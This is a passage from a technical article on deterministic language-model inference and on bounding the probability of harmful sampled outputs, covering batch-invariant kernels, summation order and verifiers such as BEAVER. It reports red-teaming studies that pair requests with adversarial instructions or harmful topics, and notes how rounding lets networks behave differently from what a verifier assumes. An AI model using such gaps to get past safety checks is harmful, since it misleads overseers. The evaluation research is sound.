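The simplest solution for normalisation is to process each token on a single core. Small batches then leave some cores idle, but they finish quickly anyway. Alternatively, the kernel can always split each sum as finely as a small batch needs, which makes large batches somewhat slower. A batch-invariant matrix product also keeps each dot product on one core, so it can't use split-K to speed up small batches.

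During generation, attention kernels have to split long sequences to keep the cores busy. They can do this without introducing variation if they fix the size of the pieces rather than the number. With a size of 256 tokens, a sequence of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of server load.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used language-model servers, have adopted this approach. LMSYS also had to change how SGLang divides long prompts into chunks. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive, the server processes at most 8,192 tokens at once, and the attention kernel uses pieces of 2,048. The first chunk has room for the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so it would end 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece. A longer or shorter first prompt would move this cut and change the summation order. SGLang's deterministic mode therefore cuts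 prompts only at multiples of 2,048, which leaves the last 144 places in this chunk empty.

LMSYS tested the result on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials for each combination of prompts, batches and attention library. The ordinary kernels produced as many as 18 different answers in one test, while the batch-invariant kernels produced only one in each test.

### What batch invariance costs

In Thinking Machines' own test, a job that took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels took 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones, 62% longer. LMSYS reduced the average increase to 34% with two attention libraries, and the increase ranged from 24% to 46% across workloads. With a third library, the increase was 45% to 55%. The 2.8-fold speed-up that LMSYS also advertises compares two versions of the deterministic mode, one of which launches kernels more efficiently.

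Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. The same work therefore takes 32% to 56% longer, so the two sets of measurements roughly agree. Much of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA's cuBLAS library reached 527 trillion operations per second, while Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion.

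Users of a busy server can notice a larger delay because slower processing makes requests queue. The median response time rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18.

The deterministic mode also slows down requests that don't need it. With 11 ordinary requests in a batch, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

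### Generating first and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to make the output of selected requests repeatable without slowing down the others. It generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks the selected requests' tokens in a second pass that always has the same shape. Most GPU kernels sum in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so the second pass is repeatable without new matrix kernels.

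Suppose the server has confirmed one token and the fast kernels generate three more. The checking pass processes the four tokens together and computes which token should follow each. If the first three results match the generated tokens, the server accepts those tokens and the fourth result. If only the first matches, the server keeps it, takes the next token from the checking pass and discards the other two generated tokens. Fast generation resumes from there. Each check therefore adds at least one confirmed token.

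Even when the tokens match, the fast kernels may have stored slightly different keys and values in the KV cache. The server overwrites these with the values from the checking pass so that the differences can't affect later tokens.

Checking many tokens at once is efficient, but a mismatch then wastes more work. With Llama-3.1-8B, recomputed tokens amounted to about 7% of those returned when the server checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together. When it checked 64 tokens from each of eight requests, it recomputed less than 3% of tokens on seven of eight workloads and at most 11% on the other.

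In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than the ordinary server. Even when every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower.

LLM-42 makes both the checking pass and the initial processing of the prompt repeatable, and the returned text depends only on these two steps. A verifier could therefore ignore the many orders in which the fast kernels do their arithmetic. This works only if the checking kernels are position-invariant, because a mismatch changes where the next stretch begins and so where each token falls within it.

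### The same result on different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't fix the order in which several GPUs combine their partial sums. Zhang and colleagues solve this with kernels that use the same balanced tree within each GPU and between GPUs. If a kernel divides a long dot product into eight pieces with totals $q_1$ to $q_8$, it always computes

$$\big((q_1+q_2)+(q_3+q_4)\big)+\big((q_5+q_6)+(q_7+q_8)\big).$$

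One GPU can evaluate the whole tree. With two GPUs, each evaluates one of the outer brackets, and with four, each evaluates one of the inner brackets. The additions between GPUs then complete the same tree.

Zhang and colleagues combined these kernels with batch-invariant ones and tested four models in up to 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size. Each prompt produced the same text in every combination. On four NVIDIA H20 GPUs, responses took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary kernels. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this increase, and the shared tree for another 5 to 30.

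Developers may accept this drawback in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. The two programs often run on different numbers of GPUs, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. With the shared tree, their probabilities matched exactly, and a small model trained this way solved 73% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 60% using ordinary kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes another system that achieved exact agreement but made training 2.4 times slower.

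### More precise arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It stores the weights in bfloat16, converts each layer's weights to float32 just before using them, and calculates in float32. The conversion is exact. Storing eight billion weights this way takes 16 GB, compared with 32 GB in float32. Calculating in float32 is slower, however, because GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster.

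LayerCast does not fix the order of summation, so it makes differences rarer without removing them, as in the float32 tests by Yuan and colleagues. A verifier would therefore still have to cover every order, but its error bounds could be much smaller because the unit roundoff falls from $2^{-8}$ to $2^{-24}$ wherever float32 replaces bfloat16.

### Sums that give the same result in any order

Order has no effect on a sum if none of its additions needs rounding. In float32, this is the case when all the terms are multiples of some power of two, $g$, and

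$$\sum_i |x_i| \le 2^{24}g.$$

Every partial sum is then a multiple of $g$ that float32 can represent exactly, provided $g$ is not too small for the format.

*Reproducible summation* rounds the terms to multiples of $g$ before adding them, so that they satisfy this condition. For 1, 1 and $2^{24}$ with $g = 2$, each 1 rounds to 0 and the total is $2^{24}$ in every order. To recover the lost accuracy, the program can add up the discarded parts separately. Here the two discarded 1s add up to exactly 2, and combining the two totals gives $2^{24}+2$. All processors must use the same $g$, so the program either fixes it in advance or first computes it from the largest term, which is the same in every order.

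The program can also keep the running total in a register wide enough to hold the exact sum, and round only at the end. For any 1,024 float32 numbers, the register needs 288 bits. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that reproducible summation methods in scientific computing often need considerable extra time and memory.

Integer networks already satisfy the condition if their registers are wide enough. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most $2^{14}$ in size, so a signed 32-bit register can add 131,071 of them without overflowing. If the register does overflow, some hardware wraps around and gives the same wrong total in every order, but hardware that stops at the register's largest value can give totals that depend on the order. With a maximum of 127, for example, $(100+100)-100$ gives 27, but $(100-100)+100$ gives 100.

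The program must also do the sums in integers. Many language models store their weights as integers to save memory but convert them to floating-point numbers before multiplying, so their sums still depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

### What determinism gives a verifier

Szász and colleagues show in Proposition 6.1 that if a system uses one summation tree for each sum, interval arithmetic that follows the same tree gives bounds that contain the program's result. For example, if a program adds the ones first in a float32 neuron that sums 1, 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$, a verifier that uses the same order can prove that the total is exactly 2.

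To follow an execution in this way, the verifier needs to know:

- the summation tree of every reduction;
- the number format of the inputs, products and running totals, and where the program converts between formats;
- the rounding rule, and whether the program uses fused multiply-adds;
- the code or error limits of functions such as the exponential.

More precise methods such as DeepPoly rearrange the network's formulas instead of following the program's additions one by one, so they still need an allowance for rounding error. Knowing the summation tree, which describes how the program groups its additions, can make this allowance much smaller because the error bound depends on the tree's height.

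Determinism also makes testing more informative. If a system has only one execution per input, running it once shows whether it satisfies the property at that input. Without determinism, an input that passes once could fail in a later run that sums in a different order.

These benefits do not yet extend to language models, for which engineers developed most of these kernels. Those models have billions of weights and are far larger than the image classifiers that current verifiers handle.

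### Recovering a hidden summation order

A repeatable kernel may still have an unknown tree, especially if its source code is closed. FPRev recovers trees from a program's outputs. It sets one term to a very large number $M$, another to $-M$ and all the rest to 1. Every 1 that the program adds to $M$ or $-M$ before the two cancel is lost to rounding, and the ones it adds afterwards survive. If $i$ and $j$ are the positions of $M$ and $-M$, the output for a sum of $n$ terms is

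$$n - (\text{number of leaves below the node where } i \text{ and } j \text{ meet}).$$

The table shows three such tests on a sum of four terms, with $M = 2^{30}$ in float32. The serial tree is $((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4$, and the balanced tree is $(p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)$.

| Position of $M$ | Position of $-M$ | Output of serial tree | Output of balanced tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
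| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The first test can't distinguish the two trees, but either of the others can. Testing every pair of positions determines the whole tree. A sum of 1,024 terms has 523,776 pairs, but a program can skip any pair whose result follows from earlier tests.

Rounding rules need separate tests. In float32, for example, $2^{24} + 1.5$ gives $2^{24}+2$ if the hardware rounds to nearest and $2^{24}$ if it cuts off the extra digits. Researchers need such tests for tensor cores because NVIDIA doesn't document how they round or how many bits their internal sums keep.

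Tensor cores can also add several products in one step, which can invalidate the proof of Proposition 6.1 because the proof requires that larger inputs never produce a smaller sum. Suppose an adder lines up all its terms with the largest one, keeps 24 bits and cuts off the rest. Given $2^{24}-1$ and four ones, it keeps every 1 and returns $2^{24}+2$. If the first term rises to $2^{24}$, the smallest unit it keeps becomes 2, so it drops all four ones and returns $2^{24}$. A verifier can't safely bound such an adder's output by evaluating it at the ends of the input intervals. It could add an allowance for the bits cut from each term, but calculating that allowance requires the adder's width.

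### When the hardware or software changes

A proof that assumes one summation tree no longer applies when the tree changes, so it has to specify the chip, the number of GPUs, the software versions and the settings.

Whether batch invariance is guaranteed also depends on the platform. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists recent NVIDIA GPUs, three families of AMD GPUs and some Intel processors. Huawei's Ascend chips need a separate library of operations, according to the corresponding vLLM page, also titled *Batch Invariance*. SGLang's deterministic mode, which LMSYS released in 2025, initially worked on one or two GPUs but did not support larger groups or mixture-of-experts models.

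Even supported hardware needs testing. The developer monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that generates the same text twice by greedy decoding, once processing four tokens at a time and once processing one. The two texts should match when batch invariance is switched on. They did on other hardware, but the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, which the post's title attributes to a failure of batch invariance.

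### Does one network work for every order?

Changing the summation order can change what a network computes, but someone who knows the order in advance can design a network for it. A reduction order $S$ assigns one tree to each length of sum. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* proves that, under mild conditions, for any such $S$ and any function $f$ from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs, there is a four-layer network that computes $f$ exactly when it runs with order $S$.

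The conditions concern the activation function and the range of inputs. For instance, the first layer must be able to produce different outputs for any two different inputs. The result covers ReLU, tanh, GELU and other common activations, including implementations with small rounding errors.

The theorem fixes the order first and then constructs the network:

$$\text{for every } S \text{ there is a } g_S \text{ that computes } f \text{ under } S.$$

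This does not provide a single network that computes $f$ under every order, though some functions have one. For example, a network that computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ with one neuron and no bias works under every order because it involves no addition. But a developer who builds a network for one order can't assume it will compute the same function after a software update changes that order.

The theorem also covers networks whose activation function returns its input unchanged. In real arithmetic, such a network can only compute a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. Floating-point rounding makes these networks nonlinear, and they can represent any function over a very wide range of inputs. So for a known order, there is a network that a real-arithmetic verifier would treat as a linear function plus a constant but that behaves very differently when it runs. The theorem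 doesn't limit the width of these networks, so they could be too large to build.

### Does determinism hide a model's behaviour?

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference should not be the default for language models. A model defines a probability distribution over answers, and producing only one answer per prompt hides the others, including rare but dangerous ones. They would rather keep the distribution and the meaning of the answers stable than make every bit identical. They accept determinism for debugging, regression tests and some reinforcement learning.

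One experiment tested 17 models on four language tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions. The deterministic condition used one greedy answer. The other condition sampled ten answers at a *temperature* of 0.7 (temperature controls how often less likely tokens appear) and took a majority vote. The measure was each model's accuracy on the reworded questions divided by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling.

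This comparison changes how the program chooses tokens and gives one condition ten attempts instead of one, so it does not test deterministic kernels. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, run on their owners' servers, where outside researchers can't choose the kernels. Joshi and colleagues distinguish numerical variation from deliberate sampling at the start of their paper, but in their experiment they treat greedy decoding as the kind of determinism that batch-invariant kernels provide.

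A server that uses batch-invariant kernels can still sample. SGLang calculates its random numbers from a seed the user sends with the request, so repeating the request can give a different answer only if the seed changes.

| Way of choosing tokens | Ordinary kernels | Deterministic kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Usually similar answers, with changes where two tokens nearly tie | One answer |
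| Sampling with different seeds | Many answers, which may not repeat from the same seed | Many answers, each repeatable from its seed |

Ten seeds with deterministic kernels would therefore give Joshi and colleagues the variety they want, and anyone could reproduce the vote.

Numerical variation is a poor substitute for sampling because it does not follow the model's probabilities. In Yuan and colleagues' example, "know" was slightly more likely than "have". Sampling would choose "have" about 44% of the time, but greedy decoding in that configuration always chooses "know". How often other runs choose "have" depends on their hardware and server load. Joshi and colleagues themselves want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than "uncontrolled numeric noise", which is a reason to use deterministic kernels.

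Their warning about safety tests is sound when the deployed system samples its answers. A single greedy answer can be harmless even if the model gives a dangerous one once in a thousand samples. A proof that covers only the greedy answer has the same limitation, even if it accounts for every possible order of summation.

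## How are properties verified when outputs are sampled?

When a language model samples its tokens, almost any text has some chance of appearing. Verifiers therefore try to bound the probability of a bad output instead of proving that none is possible.

### From logits to a random token

The program first converts the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens with logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_V$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the probability of token $i$ is

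$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $\tau$ approaches 0. Very high temperatures make all tokens almost equally likely.

Many programs then remove unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table shows the effect on a vocabulary of four tokens.

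| Logit | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 1$, top-k with $k = 2$ | $\tau = 1$, top-p with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.7% | 86.7% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 24.2% | 11.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| 0 | 8.9% | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |
| −2 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the two most likely tokens total 89.9%, just short of 90%, so the third token stays.

There are several ways to draw a token from these probabilities. The most basic, according to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021), is inverse transform sampling. The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, picks a random point, and takes the token that covers it. The *Gumbel-max trick* instead adds random noise to every logit and takes the largest result:

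$$i^\star = \operatorname{argmax}_i\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\tau} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. As *FlashSampling* (2026) explains, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities without computing them. A token that truncation has removed gets a logit of minus infinity, so it can never win.

The trick is exact only for real numbers. If the largest possible $u_i$ is $1 - 2^{-24}$, the noise cannot exceed about 16.6. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that this limit made text less varied in models that generate by filling in masked tokens, and that switching the noise from 32 to 64 bits restored the variety. PyTorch's standard sampling function, which Llama and Mistral models use, relies on the same trick. A proof about softmax probabilities therefore also assumes that the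 program samples from them accurately.

### Why the property needs a probability

The exponential function is positive everywhere, so a softmax without truncation gives every token a positive probability. This probability can be tiny (at most about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ for a token whose logit is 50 below the highest), but every text up to the length limit is still possible, including every bad one. Truncation can rule out some bad texts, but a verifier must consider every remaining text to prove that none are bad. With 20 tokens to choose from at each step, there are up to $20^{100}$ texts of 100 tokens.

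Unlikely bad outputs do appear in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without special wording to get around their safety training. They took one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 samples at temperature 1. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
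|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But the low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on their answers.

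Low probabilities matter because popular models answer many requests. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives one harmful answer a day on average.

To state a probabilistic property, the verifier needs an *oracle*, a program that labels each complete answer as good or bad. It could search for forbidden words, run a code analyser or use a trained classifier. The probability of a text $s = t_1 \dots t_T$ is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a bad output is the sum over all bad texts:

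$$\mu(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}), \qquad p = \sum_{s \text{ bad}} \mu(s).$$

The verifier must prove that $p$ is below some limit. The proof depends on the oracle, so it does not cover harmful answers that the oracle labels as good.

### Adding up probability over a tree

The possible answers form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and each path from the root spells out a text. Suppose a model controls a computer by issuing two commands, each of which can be "list", "copy" or "delete". An answer is bad if it contains "delete".

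| Previous command | list | copy | delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| list | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| copy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A verifier can explore this tree one model run at a time, starting with the most likely unfinished text. It totals the probability of the texts shown to be bad and, separately, of those not yet resolved. The first total is a lower bound on $p$, and the sum of the two is an upper bound.

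| Model run | What the verifier learns | Known bad | Unresolved | Bounds on $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the prompt | "delete" is bad whatever follows | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 to 1 |
| 2, after "list" | "list delete" has probability $0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ | 0.085 | 0.25 | 0.085 to 0.335 |
| 3, after "copy" | "copy delete" has probability $0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.025$ | 0.11 | 0 | exactly 0.11 |

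The verifier can stop after any run, and its bounds will be correct. If it stops after the second, it has proved that at most 33.5% of answers are bad. It never needs to run the model after "delete", because no later command can make that answer good. This shortcut works only for properties that stay violated once they are violated. If "delete" were acceptable when followed by "copy", the verifier would have to run the model after "delete" too.

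In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) apply this method to real language models. Their verifier, BEAVER, always expands the most likely unfinished text, and stops when every unresolved text has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance the user chooses. They prove that no verifier can reach this point in fewer runs if it runs the model on one text at a time. A text can only become less likely as it gets longer, so any such verifier must expand every unfinished text whose probability is above $\varepsilon$, and BEAVER expands only those.

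The same argument limits how many times BEAVER has to run the model. Fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ texts of a given length can each have a probability above $\varepsilon$, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. For answers of up to 32 tokens and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 model runs, even though vastly more texts are possible.

With a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, each expansion would still take a lot of computation. BEAVER therefore keeps at most 500 tokens at each step and limits how many unfinished texts it stores. It counts the probability of everything it discards as unresolved, so the bounds still hold for the full model.

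### What BEAVER proved about five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. Most of the prompts combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the results don't describe everyday use. An answer was bad if it:

- contained a real email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails (privacy, up to 16 tokens);
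- matched a rule for insecure C or C++ code (code, up to 32 tokens);
- received a score of at least 0.5 from a classifier of toxic language (toxicity, up to 32 tokens).

A prompt is "risky" if BEAVER proved that more than 10% of answers were bad, "safe" if it proved that at most 10% were, and "open" if the bounds were too loose to prove either. The first two numeric columns show the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a bad answer. The others show the number of risky, safe and open prompts.

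| Model | Privacy, average bounds | Toxicity, average bounds | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
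| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The privacy bounds are tight because the answers are short and a few email addresses have most of the probability. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 model runs per privacy prompt, compared with averages of 1,139 for code and 538 for toxicity. With 32 prompts running at once, a prompt took 3.5 seconds for privacy and about two minutes for each of the other tasks. The 300 prompts for each task took less than 25 minutes in total on one H100 GPU, or on two H100s for Llama.

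Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a simpler sound verifier, which samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as this verifier did, with 4.4 times fewer model runs. Sampling is less efficient because a repeated answer adds nothing to the bounds, and each new answer requires a model run for every token.

The tolerance has a large effect on the cost. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the code task.

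| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Model runs per prompt | Average gap between the bounds | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39 points | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25 points | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15 points | 99 |

Even at the smallest tolerance, the unresolved texts have a combined probability of 15% on average, although each has at most 0.01%. BEAVER can therefore often determine whether the probability of a bad answer exceeds 10%, but to prove that it is at most one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. That is realistic only when nearly all the probability falls on a few texts. Longer answers make this harder because they can be phrased in more ways.

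Sharper sampling settings leave fewer prompts open. For Qwen3-4B, the number of open code prompts fell from 144 to 9 with a temperature of 0.7, $p = 0.8$ and $k = 20$, and to zero with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding also changes the system being verified, reducing the number of risky prompts from 103 to 85 for code and from 52 to 31 for toxicity. A certificate for greedy decoding would therefore understate the risk of a system that samples at a temperature of 1.

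For models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chain and then explored only the short answer that followed. This gives guaranteed bounds for each sampled chain, but not for other chains. On the code task, among chains whose draft code passed the security check, BEAVER proved the final answer risky for 11 of 49 from one model and 80 of 164 from another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped before reaching the insecure line, so the models had not necessarily replaced secure code with insecure code.

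BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose owner doesn't provide them.

### Proving that a rare output is possible

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree for harmful answers. They first compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to decide which branches to explore. Any harmful text they find has a known probability, and the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on $p$. The bound holds even if the activations are a wrong guide to which branches are harmful.

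The method and ordinary sampling each had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Each experiment covered several temperatures and truncation settings and took about an hour on an H100. At a temperature of 1 and $k = 10$, sampling found no harmful answers, so it could only give an upper bound on their probability, with 95% confidence.

| Model | Request | Proved lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
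|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Making an explosive | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Making an explosive | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Robbing a bank | $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.102 |

The true probabilities could lie anywhere between these bounds. The lower bounds prove that harmful answers are possible, but that is true of nearly any model sampled without truncation. The search also produces examples that developers can use in training. However, a method that only finds bad answers cannot prove a prompt safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own implementation of this method on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget as BEAVER. On toxicity, it proved 20 prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER proved 47.

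### Model checking with likely tokens only

Some properties concern the order of events, such as whether an agent logs in before it reads private data. *Probabilistic model checking* handles these by describing a system as a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) is a language for stating properties of such chains. For example,

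$$P_{\le 0.01}(F\ \text{bad})$$

requires that the system eventually reach a bad state with a probability of at most 1%. The operator $F$ means "eventually", and $G$ means "always".

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies probabilistic model checking to text generation. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a Markov chain in which each state is a text and each transition adds a token. To keep the chain small, the tool selects only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or when it has selected $k$ of them. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state, where generation ends. A measure such as a sentiment score assigns each text a number, and the model checker Storm then computes the probability that the property holds.

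The restriction can hide behavior that is possible in the full model. In the two-command example with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $k = 2$, the tool keeps "list" and "copy" at every step and drops "delete". The probability of eventually deleting is therefore 0 in the restricted chain, compared with 0.11 in the full model. In the restricted chain, all of that probability goes to the terminal states.

Gross and colleagues state that their results are exact only for the restricted process. They tested six models with continuations of up to ten tokens. The times below include building the chain and checking it. "Male terms" means the text leaned towards male words after the opening "The player won because", and "copying" means it closely matched the continuation of a famous line from *Lolita*.

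| Property | Model | $\alpha$, $k$, tokens | States | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male terms | Gemma-2B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 |
| Male terms | Llama-2-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.0003 |
| Male terms | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 0.0365 |
| Copying | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 1.5 minutes | 0.06 |
| Copying | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 2.3 minutes | 0.33 |
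| Positive sentiment after "The exam was" | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 185 | 11 seconds | 0.10 |
| Readable throughout, after "Our story" | Gemma-2B | 0.6, 3, 10 | 3,906 | 1 minute | 0.0158 |

If each step keeps 80% of the probability, the chain retains about a third of it after five tokens, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The other two thirds end up in terminal states. The chain can retain even less if it reaches the limit of $k$ tokens first. Mistral's figure of 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound for the full model, and the true probability could be much higher. Adding the probability of reaching a terminal state would give an upper bound, which is how BEAVER treats unresolved texts.

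In a small comparison on Gemma-2B with two tokens and $\alpha = 0.9$, raising $k$ from 9 to 32,000 changed the result from 0.004 to 0.005. It also increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the time from about 30 seconds to 11 minutes. Restricting $k$ to 9 therefore made little absolute difference, but the error could be much larger with ten tokens than with two.

This method may suit agents' plans better than ordinary text, because plans have fewer possible steps and their order matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes checking properties such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". None of the studies it includes had applied PCTL model checking to agents' plans. The survey suggests learning the Markov chain from records of the agent's behaviour. The result would depend on how well the learned chain represents the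 agent, so it would also need a statistical guarantee.

### Guarantees from repeated draws

Sampling can give a statistical guarantee without exploring a tree. Suppose someone draws $n$ independent answers to a prompt and finds no bad ones. If the probability of a bad answer were $p$, the chance of this happening would be $(1-p)^n$. Values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, so the 95% upper bound is

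$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent draws contain no bad answers, the probability of a bad answer is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, where the 3 approximates $\ln 20$. Establishing a limit of 1% at that confidence takes 299 clean draws, and a limit of one in a million takes 2,995,731. If one of the draws is bad, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

These are special cases of the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which covers any number of bad answers. Nazeri and colleagues use its two-sided version, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper bound and gives an upper bound of about $3.7/n$ when a test finds no bad answers. Their upper bound of 0.264 for Phi-4 matches the exact formula's result for 12 draws.

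The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the vocabulary or the number of possible texts, and the tester doesn't need to see token probabilities. This makes sampling the most practical of the three approaches for long answers and closed models. However, a model's true probability of a bad answer must be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If that probability is one in ten million, three million draws still have a 26% chance of including at least one bad answer.

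*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts to certify that a defence would detect them despite changes to their wording. Running these tests for all configurations of the experiment took roughly two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. On the same machines, three million samples for one prompt would therefore take at most about 20 hours, though the time for ordinary answers depends on the model and the length of the answers.

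The guarantee can also fail if developers use the same data to choose a version and to certify it. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to certify prompts for a model that filters out attacks, and keeps the examples for certification separate from those used to design the prompts. If a developer tests 20 versions on the same data and keeps the one with no failures, that version may have been lucky. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance that the bound is wrong by 20, which raises the bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

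The draws must also come from the deployed system. If a developer samples on a quiet server with one type of GPU, the bound applies only to that environment. If the server's load varies during the test, the bound applies to the mixture of executions that occurred. Executions that happen only under heavy load could be more likely to give bad answers, but this would not affect the result of a test without heavy load.

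A bound for one prompt does not apply to another. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Wadhwa and colleagues address this by drawing prompts at random from a defined collection and running BEAVER on each. For all five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy collection were risky.

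*Importance sampling* needs fewer draws to estimate a small probability. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe model $q$ and correct for the difference with weights:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mu(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,[s_i \text{ is bad}],$$

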